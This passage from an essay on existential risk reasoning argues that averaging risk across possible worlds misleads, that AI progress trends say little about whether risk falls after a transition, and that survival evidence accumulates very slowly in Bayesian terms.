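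The forum discussion also exposed an easy error in averaging over paths. Suppose that risk is equally likely to be 40% in every century or 0.1% in every century. By the simple formula for constant risk, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v in either case. But the average risk this century is about 20% and the average value of the future is about 500v, so multiplying the averages makes the same cut seem to be worth 2% of 500v, or 10v. This combines the danger of one world with the long future of the other. The AI argument works only if a single world has both high risk this century and a long future.

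### What evidence could overcome a low prior

In 2022 MacAskill complained that the case for either worldview rested on informal arguments, without data, extrapolated trends or well-understood mechanisms. Researchers have since measured how quickly AI systems are improving, and those trends partly address his complaint because they are evidence that the transition is near. But they do not help us tell whether risk will fall afterwards, since we would see the same rapid progress in a world where risk stayed high permanently.

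This distinction limits how much the trends can raise our credence. If they raise our credence that risk will peak this century from 1% to 50%, but we think there is only a 1% chance that a lasting fall would follow such a peak, our credence in both the peak and the fall rises from 0.01% to 0.5%. Even certainty about the peak would raise it only to 1%.

Surviving the transition would provide some evidence about whether the risk had fallen, but that evidence would accumulate very slowly. A century without a catastrophe is only 1.25 times as likely at a risk of 0.1% per century as at 20%. Ten such centuries would give a Bayes factor of about 9. Distinguishing a risk of one in ten thousand per century from one in ten million with a Bayes factor of 10 would take about 2.3 million years of survival.

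Evidence for a very low risk must therefore come from understanding what keeps it low. It would help to have proof that AI systems keep their goals through many rounds of retraining, that rivals can verify each other's AI, and that defences against engineered diseases work against attackers using the best available AI. People could test all of these during the transition. Good results would rule out some ways for risk to stay high, but tests can cover only the dangers somebody has thought of.
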